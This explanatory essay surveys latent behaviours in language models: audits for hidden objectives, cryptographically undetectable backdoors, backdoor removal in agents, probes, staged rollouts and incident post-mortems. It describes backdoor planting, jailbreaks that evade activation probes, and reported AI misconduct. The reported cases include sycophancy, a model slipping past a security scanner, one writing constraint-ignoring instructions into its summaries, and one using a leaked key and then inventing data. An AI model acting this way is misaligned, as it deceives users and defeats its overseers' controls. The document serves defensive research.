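A hidden behavior may be a tendency that appears in some situations without an exact trigger and that the model doesn't admit to. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover such a tendency. They trained a model to do whatever the scoring models used in RLHF would rate highly, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. The comparison is weak because only one team lacked access, but the result is what one would expect if the training data made the search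 much easier.

Four teams of experts are too slow and expensive for comparing many tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead, and tested it on 56 models rather than one. Each model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behavior in two ways and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 versions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was correct.

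With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts for an unusual way of running the suspect:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator has begun | 51.6% |
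| Pushing internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The second tool in the table works almost the same way as the first step of the Microsoft scanner. A model trained not to reveal a secret when it writes as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

Tools that read or change the model's internal activity did worse than these three. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but not with models that had learned it from example conversations. The best prompting tools also lost most of their advantage on the example-trained models that had the stronger training against confession. These differences matter because a real developer would not know how the model had learned the behavior.

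Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, sometimes it could not separate the evidence from noise, and sometimes it noticed the evidence but did not find the right explanation. A stronger investigator might do better on all three counts, so the internal tools' low scores may partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

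Results also depended heavily on the behavior. In 64 attempts with chat alone, the investigator found a model's concern for animal welfare 60 times and a tendency to defer to users 17 times. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the deference more often (41 times) but the concern for animals less often (37 times). The transcripts seem to have drawn its attention to some problems and away from others.

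### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods look for traces. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors leave none that anyone could find in a reasonable time. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

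The first of their two results applies to any classifier, but only if the bank is limited to submitting applications and seeing the decisions. It uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company modifies the model to check each application for a valid signature, perhaps hidden in the last digits of the loan amount. Without the key, the bank could not find a single application on which the original and backdoored models disagree, even if it had access to both. Even someone who had seen several doctored applications could not make a new one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of everyday computer security.

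The second result is stronger because it holds even when the bank can read everything, including the weights and the training data. But it covers only two simple kinds of network, both built on random numbers. In one, called random Fourier features, the software passes the input through a large set of randomly chosen waves and then learns how to combine the results. The company follows this procedure exactly and uses the correct data, but it draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof for the other kind of network, which has a single layer of hidden neurons, assumes that a different problem is also too hard for any efficient algorithm.

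Neither proof is about large language models trained in the usual way. Others have extended the second result since 2022. Khilar mentions proofs for image networks that start from a pretrained model, and for a class of deeper networks where even unlimited computing power would not help. In all of these proofs, however, the attacker constructs the weights or controls the random numbers. Researchers have mostly studied attacks on language models that work by poisoning the data, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably be detectable.

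*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes part of this precise. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. If no efficient method can learn the trigger from examples, the attacker's training can't have taught it to the model either.

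Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, much as some encryption schemes do, and accuracy stayed at about 50 percent for both sides. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but could not recognize new triggers.

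To use this result, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which are hard to get when nobody knows the trigger. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by trigger inversion, using backdoors that require several strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this worked about as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed. Kaneko's proof is about working out the rule from such examples, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender who has only the files will notice that there is a backdoor.

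The corresponding problem is easier in ordinary software. A programmer can store a scrambled version of a password so that nobody can work out the password from the code, but a reader can still see that the program checks for one. Goldwasser's second result rules out detecting even the presence of such a check in the networks it covers. Accidental latent behavior differs because nobody has designed it to be hard to find, but the proofs don't guarantee that anyone will find it.

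Attackers who control the training can also use simpler methods than cryptography. Khilar's second attack only added one term to the training loss. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover this attack, because information about the trigger enters through the loss as well as the labels.

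## Removing a latent behavior once it is known or suspected

Once developers find a dormant fault in a program, they can usually delete or correct a few lines and check that the fault is gone. They can't remove a behavior from a neural network as cleanly, because the weights that produce it also contribute to other behaviors.

### Deleting code, and reasons for keeping it

Aviation's basic rule for dead code is to delete it. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) describes one exception. Developers may leave code that got into the source by mistake if they show that it is absent from the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases. NASA advises its programmers not to rely on this. A compiler, which turns source code into an executable program, may leave dead code out, but people still have to maintain it in the source.

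DO-178C has looser requirements for deactivated code, which developers include on purpose. If no configuration should ever run it, they may be able to verify it less thoroughly than the rest of the program. Safety then depends mostly on the mechanism that keeps the code off. At Knight, a flag on each order kept unused code off until developers reused the flag.

A deletion is easy to check. Developers can search the source, inspect the executable program and compare the copies on different machines. Comparing copies would have exposed Knight's eighth server. Tests provide further evidence, but a NASA tutorial (2001) on the older standard, DO-178B, explains that tests written from the requirements cannot by themselves rule out unintended functions. If a coverage tool also shows that those tests ran all the code, the program is much less likely to contain a function that nobody asked for. If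 some code did not run, developers should find out why it is there. Writing a test from the code itself would prove little, because people tend to accept whatever the code does as the correct result.

Organizations still keep old code, partly because deleting it can break something. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 began when engineers switched off a testing tool they did not need. Before deleting code, NASA advises programmers to check that no other process uses it, especially if several projects share the software. The check may be difficult if nobody is responsible for all the projects.

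Cost also affects the decision to remove dormant code. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to meet its rules. A company that reuses approved software unchanged can often rely on the original approval, but if it modifies the software, it has to analyze the effects of the change and verify the result. It therefore pays immediately to delete a function, even though leaving the function in may cost nothing for years. A long record without failures is weak evidence that the old code is safe. According to Pothon, developers who cite such a record under DO-178C have to consider whether any code was deactivated during that time.

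### What removal means in a network

Further training can damage a network's other abilities and still leave the unwanted behavior in place. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets out two conditions for a successful removal. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the repaired ones and $\tau(x)$ for the prompt $x$ with the trigger added, they are

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

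When a prompt contains the trigger, the repaired model should respond as the original model did to the same prompt without it. Its answers to ordinary prompts should stay the same. Anyone can test the ordinary answers, but testing the triggered ones requires the trigger, which the paper assumes the defender knows.

Removal can work very well when the trigger is known. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents that were based on the small model Qwen3-8B and handled files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment. The triggers included the user's location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the agent on examples in which the trigger was present but the agent did nothing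 harmful. In 37 of 40 runs, the trigger no longer set off the planted action in any test. In the other three, it still did so 1 to 2 percent of the time.

### Overwriting a backdoor with an unknown trigger

A defender who only suspects a backdoor has no such examples. Ordinary safety training is a poor substitute, since it left the backdoors in the largest *Sleeper Agents* models mostly intact. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method in which the defender installs their own backdoor, with a different trigger and action, and then trains it away in the hope that the attacker's backdoor will disappear with it.

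The defender's backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 attempts. Installing it had very different effects on the attacker's backdoor:

| Attacker's backdoor after the defender installed another | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognized, but original action gone | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action at least half the time. A defender who stopped there could have replaced one harmful action with another.

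Training away the defender's backdoor also removed most of what remained of the attacker's, which then worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The method succeeded in 21 of 22 runs when the agent learned simply to carry out the user's task, but in only 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. Relatively few of these runs started with a backdoor that had fully survived the previous step, so the success rate for such backdoors may be lower.

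Training the agents simply to carry out the task lowered the share of ordinary tasks they completed by about four percentage points. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B completed only 50 to 69 percent, depending on the type of task. Narrow training data can do much more damage. The researchers trained a control model only on small, harmless variations of eight everyday tasks. It failed all 26 test tasks because it never marked the end of its reasoning, so the software could not read its commands.

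An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, installing the defender's backdoor erased only 36 percent of them. Training the defender's backdoor away still cleared 19 of the attacker's 21 backdoors in the models tested. In another experiment, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and removed that backdoor directly, which also cleared 52 of the 60 others. But in one model, after researchers removed a backdoor triggered by internet addresses, another that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time. A developer who removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that it was the only one or that removing it also removed the others.

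How well a backdoor works may also be a poor predictor of how hard it is to remove. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the defender's first step and planted them again, using training examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the same step erased four of the five.

These experiments may make removal look easier than it would be in practice. The training examples taught each agent to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before the harmful action. When both backdoors had triggers of the same type, they shared this phrase, and the attacker's original action never fully survived. Huang and colleagues think the defender's training overwrote the action that followed the phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce its trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning may also account for part of the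 effect, since it has substantially weakened backdoors in some other agents. All the results come from one model and one simulated environment.

### Keeping a backdoor from forming

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* describes a method that works earlier, while a model is being fine-tuned on data that may be poisoned. It requires other backdoored models to learn from, but not the trigger.

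In one study, researchers split the internal activity of Qwen3-8B into features and compared these features in clean and backdoored versions of the model on the same prompts. The three backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, write a fixed threat, or refuse to work without a password. Five features each ranked among the ten that changed most for at least two of the backdoors.

To test whether these features mattered, the researchers changed them while the model was running. With $h$ for the internal activity and $d_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, they used

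$$h' = h + \alpha d_i,$$

where a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature and a positive one strengthens it. Suppressing one of the five completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on one that made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing another reduced the sentiment backdoor's success by 96 percent. A defender who does not know what the backdoor does would not know which feature to suppress.

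The prevention method, called concept ablation fine-tuning, therefore suppresses all five features during training, so the model has to learn from the new data without them. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests from 95 to 3 percent. The rate for a backdoor that gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country fell from 89 to 2 percent. The rate for the sentiment backdoor, which was not used to choose the features, fell from 100 to about 9 percent. The method was weaker against backdoors that cause refusals, perhaps because a model needs the same features to refuse requests it should refuse. In the small model Gemma-3-4B, it lowered the rate for the country backdoor only from 32 to 29 percent.

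The method seems to cause little loss of ability compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.0 percent with the method and 63.3 percent without it, and the two Gemma models also did slightly better with it. Two larger Qwen models scored about 25 percent either way, no better than guessing among four answers, so their scores can't be used to judge loss of ability.

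This method could help a company that fine-tunes a model on outside data. It does not remove a backdoor from a finished model, and an attacker who controls the training can skip the method. It may also offer little protection against inductive backdoors, which the shared features did not reliably control.

### Blocking the trigger or the action

Developers who cannot remove a behavior can try to keep its trigger from reaching the model. This works best when they can list the triggers exactly. For example, Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens. The fault was still in the weights, but the model no longer received the tokens that exposed it.

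Most triggers are harder to list. A filter for the full DEPLOYMENT trigger would let through the fragments of it that also worked on some of Bullwinkel's models. A filter for the word "fish" would have missed the question about the maritime industry that sometimes set off the model trained on poisonous recipes. A broader filter would catch more triggers but also block many ordinary questions about the sea.

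An added instruction can describe the unwanted behavior, so the developer doesn't have to list its triggers. But it works only while it is in the prompt and the model follows it. OpenAI's instruction against goblins suppressed the habit in Codex until a user started the program without the instruction. Instructions can also lose their effect during a long task, as Anthropic's reminders to stay within the exercise did after a few turns. Sometimes they backfire, as the instruction never to adopt unexpected characters did in some of Dubiński's models. A developer should therefore test a new instruction as carefully as any other change to the prompt.

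In an agent, the dormant rule may be stored outside the weights, in a memory record, a plugin or a startup file. Matsuoka points out that deleting the message that contains the trigger doesn't remove a rule from the agent's memory, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious plugin. People can delete such a rule once they find it, as they would delete code. But restoring an earlier version of the system may bring it back, as Knight's engineers discovered when they reinstalled the old code.

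Matsuoka puts more trust in limits on what an agent can do. An agent without permission to change protected files cannot delete them, whatever the trigger or its wording. Such a limit would not stop a model from giving bad medical advice, because users want it to give advice.

### Telling whether a behavior is gone

A repaired model may pass its tests because the behavior is gone or because the tests no longer include anything that triggers it. These are much easier to tell apart when the trigger is known, because testers can add it to many prompts and calculate how often the behavior could still occur. If 3,000 varied prompts with the trigger produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the activation rate is about 0.1 percent. Huang and colleagues first checked many of their planted backdoors on just 16 banking tasks. After a removal, a clean result on 16 tasks would still allow an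 activation rate of up to about 17 percent at the same confidence level, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Testers also have to look for more than the original behavior. Among the backdoors that Huang and colleagues had counted as erased, some triggers still set off the defender's planted action, although the agent no longer announced them. A test for the original action alone would have missed this, but testers would be more likely to find it by comparing the repaired model's whole response with the original model's normal one, as the two conditions for removal require. They should also test altered versions of the trigger, in case training has suppressed only the exact wording.

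A model's internal activity can provide another check on whether a behavior has been removed. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) removes one backdoor at a time from models that have eight, then measures how often the others still work and how the model's activity on their trigger words has changed. Huang and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words the activity in each layer makes more likely. They examined a repaired agent that had once transferred money when it encountered a certain internet address. The address no longer caused the transfer, but words related to the trigger still appeared in the tool's estimates for some middle layers.

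It is hard to know whether such traces make the behavior easier to restore or are harmless leftovers. Before the repair, the agent had behaved normally when it saw a harmless address, even though words related to the trigger were prominent then too. A more direct test might be to strengthen the features that backdoors share and see whether the behavior returns. In one experiment, strengthening a single feature made a backdoored model misjudge the sentiment of 89 percent of texts without the trigger. Testers would also have to strengthen the same features in a clean model, because doing so might cause mistakes there too.

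If nobody knows the trigger, the best evidence may come from the removal method's record on other models. One team could plant backdoors and another could try to remove them without knowing the triggers. If a method removed 95 percent of them, we could have some confidence in it, but only against backdoors similar to those in the trial. Huang's five replanted backdoors show how much a seemingly minor difference in the training examples can matter. In the simple networks that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, a backdoor could even be undetectable by any efficient test.

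The closest equivalent to deleting code is to remove the cause from the training data and train a new model from scratch. OpenAI did part of this to get rid of the goblins. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and this approach works only if the developer can find every example that taught the behavior.

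## Catching activations in production: staged rollout, monitoring and user reports

Developers release almost every large system with some latent behavior that their tests missed or their repairs left behind. After release, they can still limit how many people an activation affects and how long it lasts. Cloudflare's engineers undid their faulty kill-switch command within 25 minutes. Anthropic needed several weeks in 2025 to find and fix three faults that made Claude's answers worse, partly because Claude kept answering throughout.

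### Limiting the damage

In a staged rollout, developers release a change to a small share of machines or users, often called the canary group, and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. A feature flag lets them set that share, or cut it to zero, without installing new code. Automatic limits cap what the software can do during the rollout, such as how many orders it can send in a minute. If the change is bad, a rollback returns everyone to the previous version.

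These tools make up for each other's weaknesses. A limit works even if nobody is watching, but it only slows the damage. Someone still has to notice the problem and undo the change by switching off a flag or rolling back. Switching off a flag may stop the harm sooner, since a rollback can take a day in a very large service.

A staged rollout helps only if the trigger occurs while the release is still small. In a service with a billion requests a day, a canary group of 1 percent receives 10 million, so a trigger found in one request in a million would occur about ten times on the first day. Google's region-by-region release did not expose the fault because the policy that triggered it arrived two weeks later and reached every region within seconds.

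The harm also has to show up in something the developers measure, and somebody has to look at it, unlike the 97 e-mails that Knight's staff left unread. Suppose users normally complain about a share $b$ of answers, and a fault raises that share by $\delta$. Over $n$ answers, the number of complaints varies by chance by about $\sqrt{bn}$. The extra complaints, $\delta n$, are three times as large as this variation when

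$$n \approx \frac{9b}{\delta^2}.$$

For crashes in a program that rarely crashes, $b$ is close to zero, so a few crashes are enough to stop a release. Users often complain about a chatbot even when nothing is wrong. If a fault raises complaints from 1 to 2 percent of answers, about 900 answers are enough to show it. But if the fault causes that increase in only 0.8 percent of answers, the overall complaint rate rises by just 0.008 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 14 million answers.

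### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, a fault in Anthropic's software began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, ones meant for a coming version that could handle much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made this error much more common. It peaked at 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

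About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message routed to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users probably got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. Comparing complaints by server might have exposed the fault much sooner. In the example above, 900 misrouted answers would be enough to reveal the fault if someone separated them from the rest, but people would do so only if they already suspected the servers.

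Two more faults appeared in late August. One was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. This fault was the easiest of the three to recognize. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The other was a latent bug in a compiler for Google's TPU chips, and a repair exposed it. When Claude picks its next token, the software considers only the most probable tokens, which together make up at least 99 percent of the total probability. Some steps in this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. If the missing token had a probability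 of 90 percent, Claude had to choose from tokens that made up the remaining 10 percent.

In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for one form of this problem. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations.

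The trigger therefore depended little on what the user wrote. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults elusive. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to the exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

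### Why Anthropic was slow to find them

Anthropic normally tries changes on a small canary group first. This did not expose the faults, because its evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting. According to McAllister, one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still finish a test task correctly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation.

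The faults also overlapped. Each caused different symptoms at different rates, and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic added another model to the list of those affected as late as September 12, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

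Privacy rules slowed the work further, because Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. A user's report therefore both warned the engineers and gave them an example they could read. The rules protect users, and faster debugging would be a weak reason to loosen them. Anthropic instead promised better tools for investigating reports, evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and continuous testing on the servers that customers use. Such testing might have caught the misrouting, which a test on a separate, correctly configured server could not.

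### Three regressions in Claude Code, spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another post-mortem with a similar pattern. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
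| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 |

Only the change for idle sessions had a hidden trigger. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. To save money and time, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn. As Claude kept working, it had less and less of its earlier reasoning to refer to, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

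The code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. Few tests include an hour's gap between messages, so most presumably never triggered the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff looking for the bug could therefore use the product normally without seeing it. They took more than a week to find the cause.

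A canary group would have triggered this bug on the first day, since people often leave their work for an hour. The harm would have been harder to notice, because an answer that is missing earlier reasoning can look like an ordinary bad one. But the bug also had a side effect that software can count. Each time it cleared the reasoning, the service could no longer reuse its stored copy of the conversation and had to process more of it again. Anthropic thinks this explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Counting these repeats in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug before anyone judged the answers.

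Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises on harmless changes.

The instruction for shorter answers limited most final responses to 100 words. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. When engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop. The lower reasoning setting was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic knew from its tests that answers would be slightly worse, but misjudged how much users would mind.

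Fortune reported on the complaints on April 14 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). By then Anthropic had undone two of the changes, and it released the third two days later. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find the problems because users sent feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce. It now plans to have more staff use the same version as customers, to evaluate every system prompt change for each model, and to gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable, after a soak period. A soak period, during which a change runs before developers widen its release, gives rare triggers more time to occur but does not make a subtle decline easier to measure.

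### The flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025

Harmful behavior sometimes improves a measurement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. The behavior appeared in ordinary conversations, without any rare trigger, but OpenAI's release tests did not measure it.

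OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those tests. The company first ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to confirm this. It decided to trust the evaluation and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

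The update combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating. Such a test is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because training has already pushed the model toward answers that earn a thumbs-up. Running it longer or with more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

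OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, the company could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback worked as intended because the previous version was known to be acceptable.

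OpenAI promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good, and this is the remedy most likely to help. It also added evaluations for sycophancy and planned to let users who want to give feedback try models early. Willison compared OpenAI's explanation of the fault in its model's personality to a good post-mortem of an outage.

### Replaying real conversations before release

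Developers can get some of the benefit of a canary group without exposing any users by replaying old conversations with a new model. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The company used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data for improving models, and software removed identifying information first.

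Williams and colleagues' forecasts of how often a misbehavior would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least half, they compared replaying with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. Where both applied, replaying correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual test did so in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing would.

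Replaying conversations can also reveal behavior that nobody anticipated. OpenAI says an automated search of replayed conversations would have shown, before release, that GPT-5.1 tended to use the browser as a calculator. The test was retrospective, so the researchers already knew about this behavior.

Agents are harder to replay because they run commands that change files or fetch web pages. Repeating those commands on live systems could be dangerous, so OpenAI had another language model imitate the results. A judge model that tried to tell the imitated runs from real ones was at first wrong only 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time and a database of earlier results.

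OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, such behavior could still occur nearly 5,000 times a day. The researchers also excluded conversations with attached files and business customers' traffic, so they would have missed a trigger in an uploaded spreadsheet. Because the method normally regenerates one answer at a time, it would be unlikely to reproduce a fault like Claude Code's, which started only after an hour's pause and then got worse with every turn. It would be more likely to catch an update like the sycophantic one, provided that someone told the judge model to look for flattery.

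### Searching conversations after release

No company can have people read a billion conversations a day, so it has to choose which ones to examine. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and then work out whether ChatGPT was responsible. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models, but most violations could still be in conversations the search doesn't select. The method would also be poor at finding sycophancy, which tends to keep users happy.

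Close monitoring is more practical when only a few people use a system. OpenAI internally tested a model that could work on its own for very long periods, the same one that had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says this limited, monitored use exposed unwanted behavior that its evaluations had missed. In one case, the model got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused the internal use, turned the incidents into new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

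### Probes as monitors

Another way to monitor a model is to read its internal activity. A probe can do this while the model is running and might raise an alarm before the answer reaches anyone. The simplest kind multiplies the activity $h(x)$ on a prompt by a fixed list of numbers $w$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x).$$

If the score $s(x)$ is above a threshold, the monitor flags the prompt. The extra computation is tiny compared with running the model.

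In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on models with planted backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. They built the probe without using the triggers, from short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They took $w$ to be the average difference in activity between the "yes" and "no" versions. The score predicted whether a model was about to show its planted behavior with an AUROC above 99 percent.

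AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random prompt that sets off the behavior, $x_+$, scores higher than a random prompt that does not, $x_-$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x_+) > s(x_-)\bigr).$$

A useless probe gets 50 percent and a perfect one 100 percent.

The researchers had trained the models to switch sharply between two kinds of behavior, which may have made the switch unusually easy to see in the models' activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not know whether deception that arose by itself would look the same. The question about danger could also matter, because a model that treats its action as permitted, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked a real company, might not register the action as dangerous. Kulumba's probes for French had likewise mostly missed the trigger in the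 Gaperon models.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested probes on less artificial deception by the model Llama 3.3 70B, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this too weak for a dependable defense.

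When harmful behavior is rare, even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model receives a billion messages a day and one in a million triggers a harmful behavior. A probe that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 950 correct flags and about 10 million false alarms a day. Such a probe could help a developer choose which messages get a slower, more careful check, but it would be too inaccurate to block answers on its own.

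Attackers can also design inputs to evade a probe. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for jailbreaks that keep a model's internal activity looking harmless. These jailbreaks cut some probes' detection rate for harmful requests from 100 percent to zero, and still worked 90 percent of the time. Ordinary users are not searching for such inputs, so the result is weaker evidence about accidental triggers.

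### Telling others what happened

A developer who learns of another company's failure can check its own systems for the same fault. Software companies have long published post-mortems for this purpose, and on September 16, 2026, after some outside pressure, OpenAI announced a similar scheme for misbehavior by its models. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

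Under the new scheme, any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer, and OpenAI expects most of them to be complex cases involving third parties. The public may therefore wait longest for cases that affected outsiders, although OpenAI may publish a first notice before its investigation ends. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

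OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports. Constantin (2026) notes in *Not solved* that all six concern unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model that had to summarize its work before continuing wrote instructions to ignore its constraints into the summary, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looking for company earnings figures found a leaked access key on a public website and used it. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up.

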